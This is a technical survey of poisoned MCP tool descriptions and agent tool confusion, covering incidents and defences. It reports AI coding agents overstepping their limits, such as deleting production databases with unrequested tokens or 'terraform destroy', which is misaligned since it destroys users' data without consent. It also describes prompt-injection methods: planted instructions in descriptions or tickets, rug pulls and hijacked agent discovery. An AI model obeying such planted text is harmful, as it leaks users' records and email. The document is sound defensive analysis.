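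Although the nine configurations had similar averages, individual models' rates varied across them. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 points, and the median spread for a model was 10.2 points. A developer who has already chosen a model could therefore still benefit from testing several frameworks.

Huang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. They tested finished products, which can have their own instructions, warnings and approval windows, while the Dynatrace study tested the libraries underneath. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six of their seven applications, so their results show that applications differ when the model stays the same, but not which matters more. The Dynatrace study varied both framework and model, so it is better evidence on that question, although only for frameworks.

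### A simple scanner

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner to see what a framework could do. When the agent first loads a tool description, the scanner checks it for encoded text, wording typical of instructions, and a length over 500 characters. They ran it on their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Scenarios caught, of 45 | Harmless descriptions flagged, of 125 |
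|---|---|---|
| Wording typical of instructions | 20 (44.4%) | 6 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 (0.8%) |
| Length | 2 (4.4%) | 3 (2.4%) |
| All three together | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The scanner caught fewer than half of the scenarios. Some of the others placed the malicious text outside the description, which was the only part it scanned, and the rest used forms that its patterns did not cover. The checks for encoding and length caught nothing that the wording check had missed, so removing them would have cut the false alarms from 7.2% to 4.8% without letting any more scenarios through in this test.

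Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as recommending it for a different kind of file. Such advice is one of the better remedies for tool confusion. In the office example, a note on `send_email` that recommends `email_group` for whole teams would help the model choose, but it might also trigger the scanner. Rejecting every flagged description would make a framework's catalogue a little safer but would also make some of its tools harder to tell apart. Having a person review flagged descriptions would avoid most of that problem.

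### Five rejected reports

Before publication, Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organizations. All five were rejected.

| Recipient | Subject | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP project's software development kit | Rug pulls | The application should review tool calls and not rely on a notice that the attacker controls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it |
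| LangChain | Missing checks on tool arguments | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

Shaikh and Montaruli describe the result as an "accountability vacuum" in which every layer of the software leaves the problem to another. The table partly supports this, but only the Haystack report specifically concerned tool poisoning. They also did not test AutoGen, since AG2 is a separate project that grew out of it. The five rejections therefore were not all refusals to check descriptions. deepset also agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

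The vendors have a good argument when the malicious server runs on the user's computer. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes that such a server can already run any code because the user has started it. Both servers in the Dynatrace study ran this way, so a real attacker in that position could have opened the planted file directly, without persuading a model to do it.

The argument is much weaker for a server on the internet or one with restricted access to the computer, because a poisoned description may be the attacker's only route to the user's files or email. The study's results probably carry over, since the description reaches the model in the same form over either kind of connection. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test this, however.

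A library also cannot determine which servers a company trusts, and a scanner that misses more than half of the attacks could create false confidence. It is therefore reasonable for LangChain to leave that judgement to the application. The MCP project is right that a notice from the attacker does not protect against a rug pull.

Applications often do not check tool descriptions for malicious instructions either. The MCP specification requires them to treat a tool's annotations, such as a label that it only reads data, as untrusted unless they trust the server. A related MCP page extends this caution to descriptions of a tool's behaviour in general, but adds that the protocol cannot enforce it. The specification's list of security duties for applications does not include checking descriptions. The MCP project acknowledges that, in practice, most applications trust any server that a user has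 installed.

Users may never see a tool's description, and they cannot vet a change they don't know about. It is fair to expect a company to vet descriptions when it first installs a server, provided that the application shows the full text, but it is not fair to expect this for later changes unless the software reports them. The application is well placed to detect changes because it receives both the old and new descriptions and can compare them without judging whether either is malicious. Frameworks could offer this comparison as a standard feature, but none of those in the study did.

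Microsoft comes close to this position in its security guidance, which advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and to review changes to them just as strictly. The advice is compatible with Microsoft's rejection of the AutoGen report, because both make the company deploying the agent responsible. But to follow it, a company needs software that shows when a description has changed.

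Model developers have the most measurable influence, but they do not guarantee resistance to these attacks. Eight of the 18 models in the Dynatrace study had names that did not specify a fixed version, so their providers could update them under the same name. A company that relies on its model to resist poisoned descriptions would have to repeat its tests after every such update, including unannounced ones.

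## Documented incidents

Laboratory attack rates do not measure how often tools and agents go wrong in ordinary use, and few real cases have been publicly documented. The two best-documented losses did not involve an attack. In one, a coding agent deleted a live database by mistake. None of the cases below is a confirmed theft through a poisoned tool description.

The table lists the main cases, from the strongest evidence of harm to the weakest.

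| Case | Date | Evidence | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | April 2026 | Harm in use | An agent's deletion of a production database |
| DataTalks.Club | February 2026 | Harm in use | An agent's choice of command, with the wrong file loaded |
| postmark-mcp | September 2025 | Malicious software in public use, victims unknown | Code |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | November 2025 | Demonstration on a shipping product | Settings, and instructions planted in a ticket |
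| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | August 2025 | Demonstration on a shipping product | Configuration |
| Microsoft's finance team | June 2026 | Scenario | A tool description |

Developers' own defect reports, which come last in this section, cover many more problems but rarely record any harm.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met an obstacle and deleted the database without asking anyone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, who wrote that a single call to the hosting company, Railway, removed both the database and its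 backups.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, describes Railway's version of the incident. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to the whole Railway account, far more than the task required. It used the token to call `volumeDelete`, which deletes a storage volume. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately.

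According to Abdelwahab, the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. In AgentGate's terms, the agent first chose the wrong action, when it should have stopped and asked, and then supplied the wrong arguments, which identified a production volume. There is no sign that a confusing tool description contributed. The agent bypassed the tools Railway had designed for agents and wrote its own request to an older part of the interface, so better tool descriptions would probably not have prevented the deletion.

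Railway recovered the data and now delays deletions through the interface by 48 hours too. Crane reported that the backups were deleted, but Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. It is unclear whether the agent mistook production for staging or knew which volume it had and misjudged the effect. Abdelwahab writes that agents often cannot tell the two environments apart, but this is a general observation, and it comes from the company whose interface allowed the instant deletion.

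### DataTalks.Club

The second loss was closer to tool confusion. On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. The work relied on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages.

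1. Grigorev added the new website to a Terraform setup that already ran the course platform of DataTalks.Club. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create it all again.
3. He stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it started to do with Amazon's command-line tool.
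4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it, and the older state file, which listed the live course platform, replaced the current one.
5. The agent wrote that it could not finish this way and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". That command deletes everything in the state file.

The agent deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of coursework, including one table with more than 1.9 million rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it after about 24 hours. He now pays roughly 10% more for his cloud services because he had to upgrade his support plan to get a quick answer.

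The agent compared two tools and chose the wrong one, `terraform destroy`, for a reason that would have been sound if the state file had still listed only the duplicates. An accurate description of the command would not have helped unless the agent had also checked what the file contained. It is unclear from Grigorev's account whether the agent noticed that the file had changed.

Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands at all. He no longer lets his agents execute Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan by hand. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Fortune's account omits the agent's change of tool. The course platform would probably have survived if the agent had not switched tools.

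### Near misses in the record

Other well-known accidents are less clear examples of misrouting or tool confusion. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, cites a Financial Times report about Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. In December 2025, the newspaper reported, an engineer let Kiro try to resolve a problem on its own, and it caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for exploring cloud costs. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same result with any developer tool or with manual work. Both accounts could be true, since a role with too much access allows an assistant to carry out a bad decision. Neither establishes whether Kiro chose the wrong tool or environment.

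In another case, a memory failure from 23 February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw lost one of Summer Yue's instructions when the software condensed its context, and she had to shut it down on the machine where it was running. The closest case to an agent using the wrong account is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, in which an assistant called Instinct sent a harmless email without asking its user, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton. The assistant correctly used her own connected account, but the tool call was unnecessary.

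Few well-sourced accidents therefore involve an agent that plainly used the wrong tool, account or environment. Such errors may be more common than this suggests, because incident databases depend heavily on publicity. The OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases from news sources (AI Incident Database, 2026), and the AI Incident Database's own entry for the OpenClaw case dates from 18 June, almost four months after the event. Crane and Grigorev both made their own cases public. A company that lost a morning's work in the same way and restored a backup would have little reason to report it.

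Most wrong tool choices do far less damage than deleting a database. If an office assistant emails one colleague when it should have told the whole team, the software reports success, and whoever notices will probably just send the message again. Even at PocketOS, Railway's interface accepted the deletion as it would have from an ordinary script. Most users can't recognize tool confusion because they don't know which other tools the model could have called.

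Grigorev said his loss was his own fault, Yue called hers a "rookie mistake", and Amazon blamed a role's settings. They may all be right, but a company that records an incident as a permissions problem or human error will miss it when it later counts how often its agents chose badly.

### postmark-mcp

A few deliberate attacks are documented more clearly, though secondary accounts are often unclear about how they worked. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The server, a package called postmark-mcp on the public JavaScript registry npm, let an AI assistant send email through the delivery service Postmark. From version 1.0.16, it also sent a blind copy of every message to the developer's server.

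A line added to the code of the duplicate Postmark MCP package put an extra address on each outgoing email after the model had made its call. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* says the line "told agents" to copy the messages, which makes it sound like a poisoned tool description. Koi encourages the same reading by remarking that an assistant would obey a tool's instruction to send copies, although its own analysis is that the assistant could not detect the extra address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a database of malicious packages, also places the change in the package's code. The two methods are easy to confuse because Invariant Labs had earlier redirected emails using only a tool description, and the victim would see much the same result.

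The model made no selection error, because the user asked for an email and the model called the email tool. The mistake came earlier, when a developer installed a package that had copied the name of Postmark's official library. Postmark says it had no part in the package and had never published its own server on npm. Koi reports that the new line of code was the only change in that version, so a check of tool descriptions would have found nothing.

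The scale is much less certain than the mechanism. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It admits that these numbers are guesses. Koi also says the tool had earned developers' trust over 15 harmless versions, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer released the malicious version on 17 September, two days after uploading the package. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, and a download may not lead to a working installation.

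The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but that did not remove it from computers already running it. There is no public count of the emails that reached his server, and neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim.

### ServiceNow's Now Assist

The next two cases are demonstrations on products that companies use, so they are stronger evidence than SpiderLabs' test with four dummy agents. Neither is known to have harmed a customer.

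ServiceNow sells software for running internal services such as IT support, and Now Assist is its set of AI agents. In November 2025, AppOmni, a security company, showed that someone with very limited access could use these agents to reach records they were not allowed to read. The attack depended on agent discovery, which lets an agent that cannot finish a task find another agent that can. Three conditions make discovery possible, and ServiceNow's defaults satisfy all of them:

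- The underlying language model supports discovery. Both of the models on offer did.
- The agents belong to the same team. Agents published to the same chat channel join one team automatically.
- The agents are discoverable. Publishing an agent makes it so.

AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello used two agents that come with Now Assist. One reads and categorizes support tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and had that user file one containing instructions to any agent that read it. An administrator then asked the first agent to handle the ticket. That agent could not carry out the instructions alone, so Now Assist's orchestrator searched for a suitable agent and brought in the second. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read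 it.

The first agent was weaker only in that it had fewer tools. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation, in this case an administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

This misrouting was unusual because the orchestrator chose an excellent match for the task, the record-keeping agent, but the task came from an attacker. An orchestrator with perfect selection accuracy would have made the same choice, perhaps more reliably.

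ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News reports that the company left the system unchanged and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that the behaviour was not a bug and said that this was what alarmed him.

ServiceNow's position is partly defensible. The feature is meant to let agents find one another, and the attack works only if the powerful tools run without a person's approval, which customers can require. The defaults are harder to defend. AppOmni found that users often do not realize that their agents share a team, and an administrator who wants a ticket categorized has not knowingly agreed to let a different agent edit records. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits from the alarm, but ServiceNow itself confirmed the behaviour. Neither company has said how many customers keep the risky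 combination of settings, and AppOmni gives no success rate for the attack.

### CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor

*CVE-2025-54136*, written by Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) for the security company Check Point, describes a vulnerability in how Cursor handled configuration files. The title is the vulnerability's CVE number, an identifier given to publicly known software vulnerabilities. Its nickname is MCPoison, although that suggests tool poisoning rather than a fault in file handling.

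A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it on the user's computer. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once, but tied that approval only to the server's name. An attacker with write access to the shared project or the user's machine could therefore replace the command after it was approved. Cursor would then run the new command each time the user opened the project, without asking again. In a demonstration, Charikov and colleagues used this flaw to gain lasting control of the computer.

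Cursor runs the command when the project opens, before the user has made a request, so the attack works without a language model reading or choosing anything. The case resembles a rug pull in that something harmless wins approval and then changes. The difference is that the attacker's program ran directly, whereas a rug pull through a description influences the model's decisions. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), also refers to the modification of a trusted configuration file.

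Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now requires new approval. The security firm Tenable says nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure. It is unknown whether anyone later attacked users who had not updated.

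### Microsoft's warning about altered descriptions

Only one of the prominent cases depends on a tool description, and it is a scenario, the finance team example described earlier. Microsoft (2026) published it on 30 June 2026. In the scenario, the team approved the outside server without a separate security review.

Microsoft calls this an "attack pattern" and describes it in four phases, with several steps that depend on a customer's settings. The company says the pattern reflects techniques "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it gives no date, victim or loss for the attack and says it is not disclosing details of any affected organization.

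"Observed" could refer to successful thefts, failed attempts or security tests, and a policy of not naming victims does not show that there were any. Microsoft has probably seen some activity of this kind and appears to have published a teaching example instead of the evidence. Four months earlier, OECD's *Security Risks of Autonomous AI Agents Using MCP in Enterprises* (2026) had classified the same general danger as a hazard with no actual incident, though that summary is AI-generated and covers the news reports behind one entry.

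### Defects that developers report

Everyday faults in multi-agent systems are mostly recorded in issue trackers, where developers report software problems. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined such reports from 21 popular projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They collected 22,848 closed issues, used a language model to pick out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and reviewed those by hand. They kept 944 and assigned each to one category.

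The largest category, with 22.0% of the issues, was orchestration and execution. Only one of its ten types concerns the choice of agent, so misrouting accounts for just part of that share. Most of the other types cover agents that run in the wrong order, loop forever, stop too early or lose information between steps.

The study's counts give a rough upper limit for selection errors. Handoff and control flow are the most frequent types in the orchestration category, so agent selection cannot have more issues than control flow. The tool category has about 87 issues, of which 69 are failed executions or faulty invocations, leaving about 18 for tool selection and wrong parameters together.

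| Type of issue | Issues | Share of 944 |
|---|---|---|
| All orchestration and execution | About 208 | 22.0% |
| Coordination and handoff | 62 | 6.6% |
| Control flow | 40 | 4.2% |
| Agent selection | At most 40 | At most 4.2% |
| Tool selection | At most 17 | At most 1.8% |
| Task allocation | 7 | 0.7% |

Agent selection, tool selection and task allocation account for at most 64 issues, or just under 7%. Some of the 30 role assignment errors also involve routing, so the total could be slightly higher.

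The true number is probably lower, because the three types include other faults. In Rehman and colleagues' example of agent selection, a CrewAI manager agent seemed not to delegate at all. In their example of a tool selection error, an AutoGen agent could use tools belonging to another agent. This is a failure to separate the agents' tools and has little to do with similar descriptions. Some handoff problems are also mechanical, such as a sub-agent that could not return control to the main agent.

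Rehman and colleagues identified 540 causes, most commonly problems with the workflow (29.4%), tool integration (11.7%) and memory (11.1%). None of their 14 categories of cause is specifically about overlapping or misleading descriptions. Only three reports (0.3% of the sample) involved security issues, and none of the examples involves a poisoned tool.

These figures reflect the problems developers report, which may differ a lot from the problems that occur. The study covers only closed issues from before mid-November 2025. More importantly, people use these trackers to report faults in the framework. If a company writes overlapping descriptions for its two email tools and the model picks the wrong one, the framework has worked correctly, and the company has no defect to report.

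## Defences against malicious descriptions

The company in the office example can check the outside translation tool before installing it, when adding it to the catalogue, and again whenever the model makes a call. The early checks take little effort, but they only cover text that the supplier has already published. Later checks can limit the damage from malicious text that nobody caught, but they slow the assistant down or block some useful work.

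### Before installation

Many companies find MCP servers through a registry, a directory of servers and their publishers. A registry can refuse a server that copies another publisher's name or whose description contains instructions unrelated to its function. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a stricter registry that approves each definition and stores the publishers' keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes.

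This kind of review should work best against impostors such as postmark-mcp. It takes reviewers' time, and it protects only companies that install from the registry. It is also weak evidence about the safety of later versions unless the registry reviews every update.

A company can also scan the descriptions itself. Invariant Labs released a scanner, MCP-Scan, ten days after it named tool poisoning. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the program reads the user's configuration files, connects to each server listed there and retrieves the tool descriptions. It analyses them partly on the user's computer and partly with Invariant's models over the internet. It looks for hidden instructions, references to tools on other servers, and changes since the last scan.

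The scan takes one command, but it sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant, which also collects them for research. That hardly matters for a public server, but a company might be less willing to share the descriptions of its internal tools.

The launch announcement gives no detection rate, and the much simpler scanner in the Dynatrace study caught fewer than half of the attacks. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a description is safe. That scanner also raised false alarms, so a warning does not prove an attack.

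The company should run the scan with an ordinary employee's permissions, because a server may show an administrator a different list of tools.

Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* documentation also describes a mode for use after installation, in which the program sits between the application and its servers, checks calls and responses for secrets and personal data, and enforces restrictions on tools. Every call then passes through an additional program.

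### Names and allowlists

An allowlist contains the servers and tools that the company has approved, and the application ignores all others. The description of an unapproved tool that an employee found online therefore does not enter the model's context. If the list names individual tools, it also excludes any that an approved server adds later.

Each entry has to identify its server reliably. Tools on different servers can have the same name, and the Model Context Protocol specification warns against relying on the name a server gives itself to tell two servers apart. An entry could instead combine the tool's name with the server's address or a label the company assigned.

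The July 2026 revision makes an allowlist easier to enforce for servers that the application reaches over the web. Each request must now include the tool's name in a header, and Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a gateway, a program through which a company routes its traffic, can authorize calls from the headers alone. The header doesn't contain the tool's description, so the gateway can confirm that `translate_text` is on the list but not that its description is still the one the company approved. A server that runs on an employee's computer and communicates directly with the application doesn't use these headers, so the application has to enforce the allowlist itself.

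An allowlist also depends on people using it. The *MCP Top 10* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists unapproved servers as a separate risk. Developers and data scientists often set up these servers for experiments or convenience, with default passwords and loose settings. A slow approval process could encourage more people to do so.

### Pinning a definition

An allowlist entry stays the same when the supplier rewrites a tool's description. Pinning detects such changes with a hash, a short value that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function even a tiny change gives a very different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with `d7a8fbb3`, but with a full stop at the end of the sentence, the hash begins with `ef537f25`.

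When the company approves a tool, the application stores the hash of its definition, $d_0$. Each time it later receives a definition $d_t$, it checks whether

$$H(d_t) = H(d_0)$$

If the hashes differ, the application withholds the tool until someone reviews the change. The hash should cover the whole definition, since the model also reads the parameter descriptions.

There are four possible cases for the translation tool a month after approval.

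| Definition at approval | Definition a month later | Hash | Is the tool's text safe now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Identical | Same | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmless, with two more languages | Different | Yes |
| Harmless | Contains a planted instruction | Different | No |
| Contains a planted instruction | Identical | Same | No |

Comparing hashes catches the rug pull in the third row, but it triggers the same warning for the two new languages in the second. It triggers no warning in the fourth row, because the definition was already malicious when the company pinned it. Pinning therefore preserves the result of the first review, even if that review missed a malicious definition.

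Computing a hash takes almost no time, but reviewing the changes takes work, and most of them will be harmless corrections and additions. An application can make the review easier by keeping the approved text and showing the reviewer exactly which words have changed.

Two of the July changes help with pinning. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server should list its tools in a consistent order, and each list must include an estimate of how long it will stay current. Both changes are meant to let applications store and reuse tool lists, but an application could also check the hashes each time it fetches a new list.

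Pinning covers only a tool's definition. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking descriptions does not cover every later change to a tool.

### Signed definitions

A digital signature can identify the publisher of a definition, which a hash cannot do. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text.

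Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures to MCP. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface combines them with version numbers, hashes and a list of the permissions each tool needs. The application handles a definition as follows:

1. It checks the signature against the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the tool is new, it asks the user to approve it.
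3. If the version number is the same as before, it compares the hash with the stored one and asks for new approval if they differ.
4. If the version is newer, it asks for approval again. If the version is older, the company's policy decides whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.
5. It stores the approved version, hash and permissions.

Bhatt and colleagues write that signatures counter tool poisoning, but they use the term for a tool that imitates a trusted one. Signatures are a strong defence against such imitation, as long as publishers keep their private keys secret and applications have the right public keys. They are a much weaker defence against a publisher that plants instructions in its own tool's description, because that publisher's signature is genuine.

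A signed definition can also include a hash of the tool's technical interface, so that a change to the interface requires a new version and new approval. The hash reveals changes to the interface but not to the program that implements it, so it only partly supports Bhatt and colleagues' claim that it makes changes behind the description visible.

The paper includes sample code and a security analysis but no measured attack rates. The drawbacks it lists are that publishers have to manage keys, applications have to validate signatures, and users face more approval requests. The largest obstacle is probably that the scheme helps little until both suppliers and applications adopt it, whereas a company can start pinning definitions on its own.

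Agent cards can carry signatures too. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued this exact card. If the orchestrator has a trusted record of which key belongs to the calendar agent's owner, it can reject a card that someone else has published under the calendar agent's name.

The signature lets the company identify who is responsible for the card's claims, but it does not show that they are true. The general assistant's owner can still sign a card that boasts it is "the best choice for any office request".

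### A fixed list of capabilities

A company can also keep the supplier's text away from the model and use it only as documentation for the developer. The developer writes a fixed list of capabilities, such as "translate a text" and "message a group", with a description and parameters for each. The model chooses from this list, and an ordinary program matches each capability to a tool.

If the model never reads a tool's description, it is unaffected by instructions planted there or by the kind of promotional wording that swayed models in Wang's advertising experiment. Shortlisting doesn't guarantee this, since the search may well return the poisoned tool.

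The model still reads what the tool returns, so an attacker who controls the tool could put instructions there. The model can also confuse two entries on the developer's own list. The main drawback is the labour, because someone has to write every entry and update it when a tool changes, and a new tool is unavailable until its entry is written. That seems reasonable for an office assistant with 30 tools, but it would be very hard to keep up for a catalogue of several thousand.

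### Limits on privileges and data

If a malicious description does reach the model, the harm depends on what else the model can do. The company could give the translation tool to a sub-agent that has no access to email or documents. The orchestrator would send this sub-agent a text and receive a translation. A planted instruction to forward a file would fail because the sub-agent could not open or send files. ServiceNow's default settings did almost the opposite by putting agents with different powers on the same team.

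Separation has drawbacks. The sub-agent might translate a contract badly because it cannot look up the company's usual terms, and every handoff is another chance to leave out something important. The sub-agent's answer also returns to the orchestrator, which has wider access and should treat the answer as untrusted text.

To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, the Model Context Protocol project recommends network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and addresses. The restrictions have to cover trusted tools as well as the translation server, because in Invariant Labs' email demonstration the trusted email tool sent the data.

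Bhatt and colleagues suggest a policy engine, a program that permits or denies each call under written rules. It receives the identity of the tool, the action, the resource and the context, such as the user's department or the time of day. In the office example, a rule might allow `send_email` to write only to company addresses unless the user approves an exception. This would stop an email redirected to an outsider, whatever caused the redirection, but it would also interrupt an employee who writes to customers all day. The check delays each call, and complicated rules are difficult to write and debug.

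Other rules depend on what data a session has already handled. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a rule that, once a session has accessed private data, blocks tools that reach the outside world. A less drastic rule marks the session as risky after it has read untrusted content and requires approval for any later action that could send data out. It would be sensible to mark sessions with an unvetted outside tool as risky from the start, because the tool's description is itself untrusted content.

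Some research designs build such limits into the agent's structure. CaMeL, for example, separates the model that plans the work from untrusted data and tracks where each value came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *MindGuard* that designs like this assume trustworthy planning, although the planner still has to read the tool descriptions. The objection is sound, so these designs need vetted descriptions or a fixed list of capabilities to start from.

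A defence that looks only at tool calls can enforce a rule that email may go only to company addresses, because checking the address doesn't require knowing what caused the call. It can't enforce rules that depend on the cause, but Wang and colleagues go too far when they call such defences "fundamentally ineffective" against poisoned descriptions.

### User approval

The MCP specification recommends showing users the arguments of a call before the application sends it, partly to prevent data theft. Approving every call would be tiresome, so tools can include annotations that help an application decide when to ask for approval. One annotation marks a tool as read-only, and another marks its changes as destructive. If a tool has no annotations, the application should assume that it can make destructive changes.

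A malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only, so an application should skip confirmation only if it trusts the server. Even for trusted servers, few products make much use of these annotations. As of March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol project, no MCP application showed them in its approval window. The closest equivalent to filtering tools by their annotations was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

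The project also reports that developers of autonomous agents find confirmations disruptive and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than the protocol offers. Both groups have a point. An approval step is worth the interruption when an action is rare and has serious consequences, such as sending a file outside the company, or when a tool's definition has changed.

### Detecting the influence of a description

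MindGuard examines why the model wrote a particular call. It uses attention, the same internal signal that Chen used to study tool confusion. In a normal call, the model mostly attends to the user's request and the description of the tool it is calling. In a poisoned call, the description of some other tool receives unusually strong attention.

MindGuard compares these influences after the model has written a call and before the application carries it out. For each tool $s$ that the model did not call, it computes

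$$\alpha_s = \frac{w(s,t)}{w(u,t) + w(c,t)}$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $c$ is the tool that the model called, and $t$ is either the choice of tool or the arguments. The influence $w$ is a sum of squared attention weights, calculated after MindGuard has removed tokens that attract attention whatever their meaning. If $\alpha_s$ exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names $s$ as the source.

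Wang and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using attacks from MCPTox. They report an average precision of 94% to 99% when the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned tool. This measure combines the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. In a harder test, the harmless calls came from contexts where the model had ignored a poisoned description, and average precision ranged from 82% to 98%.

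When MindGuard detected an attack, it correctly identified the tool responsible at least 95% of the time. It added less than a second per call and used no extra tokens.

A company would have to choose one threshold. These are the results for Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning.

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms, poisoned tool present | False alarms, no poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
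| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The results in the last row look excellent but come from a small sample. MindGuard caught 62 of 68 poisoned calls and raised no false alarms on 479 clean ones, but its actual false alarm rate could still be about 0.6%.

Even a very low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. With the model's reasoning turned on, MindGuard caught 87.4% of poisoned calls and flagged 0.4% of clean ones at its strictest threshold. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is poisoned. In a million calls, MindGuard would catch about 87 of the 100 attacks and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The reported precision is much higher because poisoned calls made up more than a third of that model's test set.

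MindGuard could raise false alarms over good descriptions because it assumes that only the user's request and the called tool's own description should influence a call. For example, the description of `send_email` might recommend `email_group` for messages to whole teams. If the model follows that advice, MindGuard could flag the call to `email_group`, even though the developer intended the description of `send_email` to influence it.

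Ordinary tool confusion might also look like an attack. When Chen's small models chose the wrong tool, the right one had usually received the most attention, so a tool the model did not call would again have a strong influence. The two studies measure attention differently, so this may not happen. If it did, an alarm would still be useful because the call was wrong, but it would flag a harmless description as malicious.

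MindGuard does not check calls to the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues leave to ordinary permission systems. Such calls accounted for about half of the vulnerable runs in the Dynatrace study. Wang and colleagues also argue that attackers would find it hard to hide the attention signal, but they describe this argument as a heuristic, not a proof.

MindGuard's most important practical limit is that it needs the model's attention weights. A company that runs an open model has them, but one that uses a closed model through an online service does not. Wang and colleagues therefore designed MindGuard mainly for model providers. A customer can still choose a closed model that did well in the Dynatrace study.

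*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that reads the content of tool calls at a gateway. It does not need access to the model, so a company could use it with any model. However, it is less precise about attacks that do not change the agent's visible behaviour.

### What the standards and guidance ask for

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 leaves most of these defences to the companies that build and run the applications.

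| Subject | Provision | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations from a server that the application does not trust | Treat them as untrusted | Required |
| A server's tool list | Do not vary it between connections | Required |
| A server's handling of calls | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs | Required |
| Tools with the same name on different servers | Distinguish them, for example with a prefix | Recommended |
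| Approval of calls | Let a person refuse, and show the arguments first | Recommended |
| Changes to the tool list | Notify applications that have asked for notices, if the server supports them | Recommended |

The requirements for servers help against careless suppliers, but a malicious server can ignore them. The Model Context Protocol project's list of changes since November 2025 does not mention signing or pinning definitions, or renewed approval after a change. It also includes none of the five proposals for new annotations that were open in March. The revision does tighten the rules on logging in to servers, which helps an application connect to the right server but does not help it judge whether that server's descriptions are safe.

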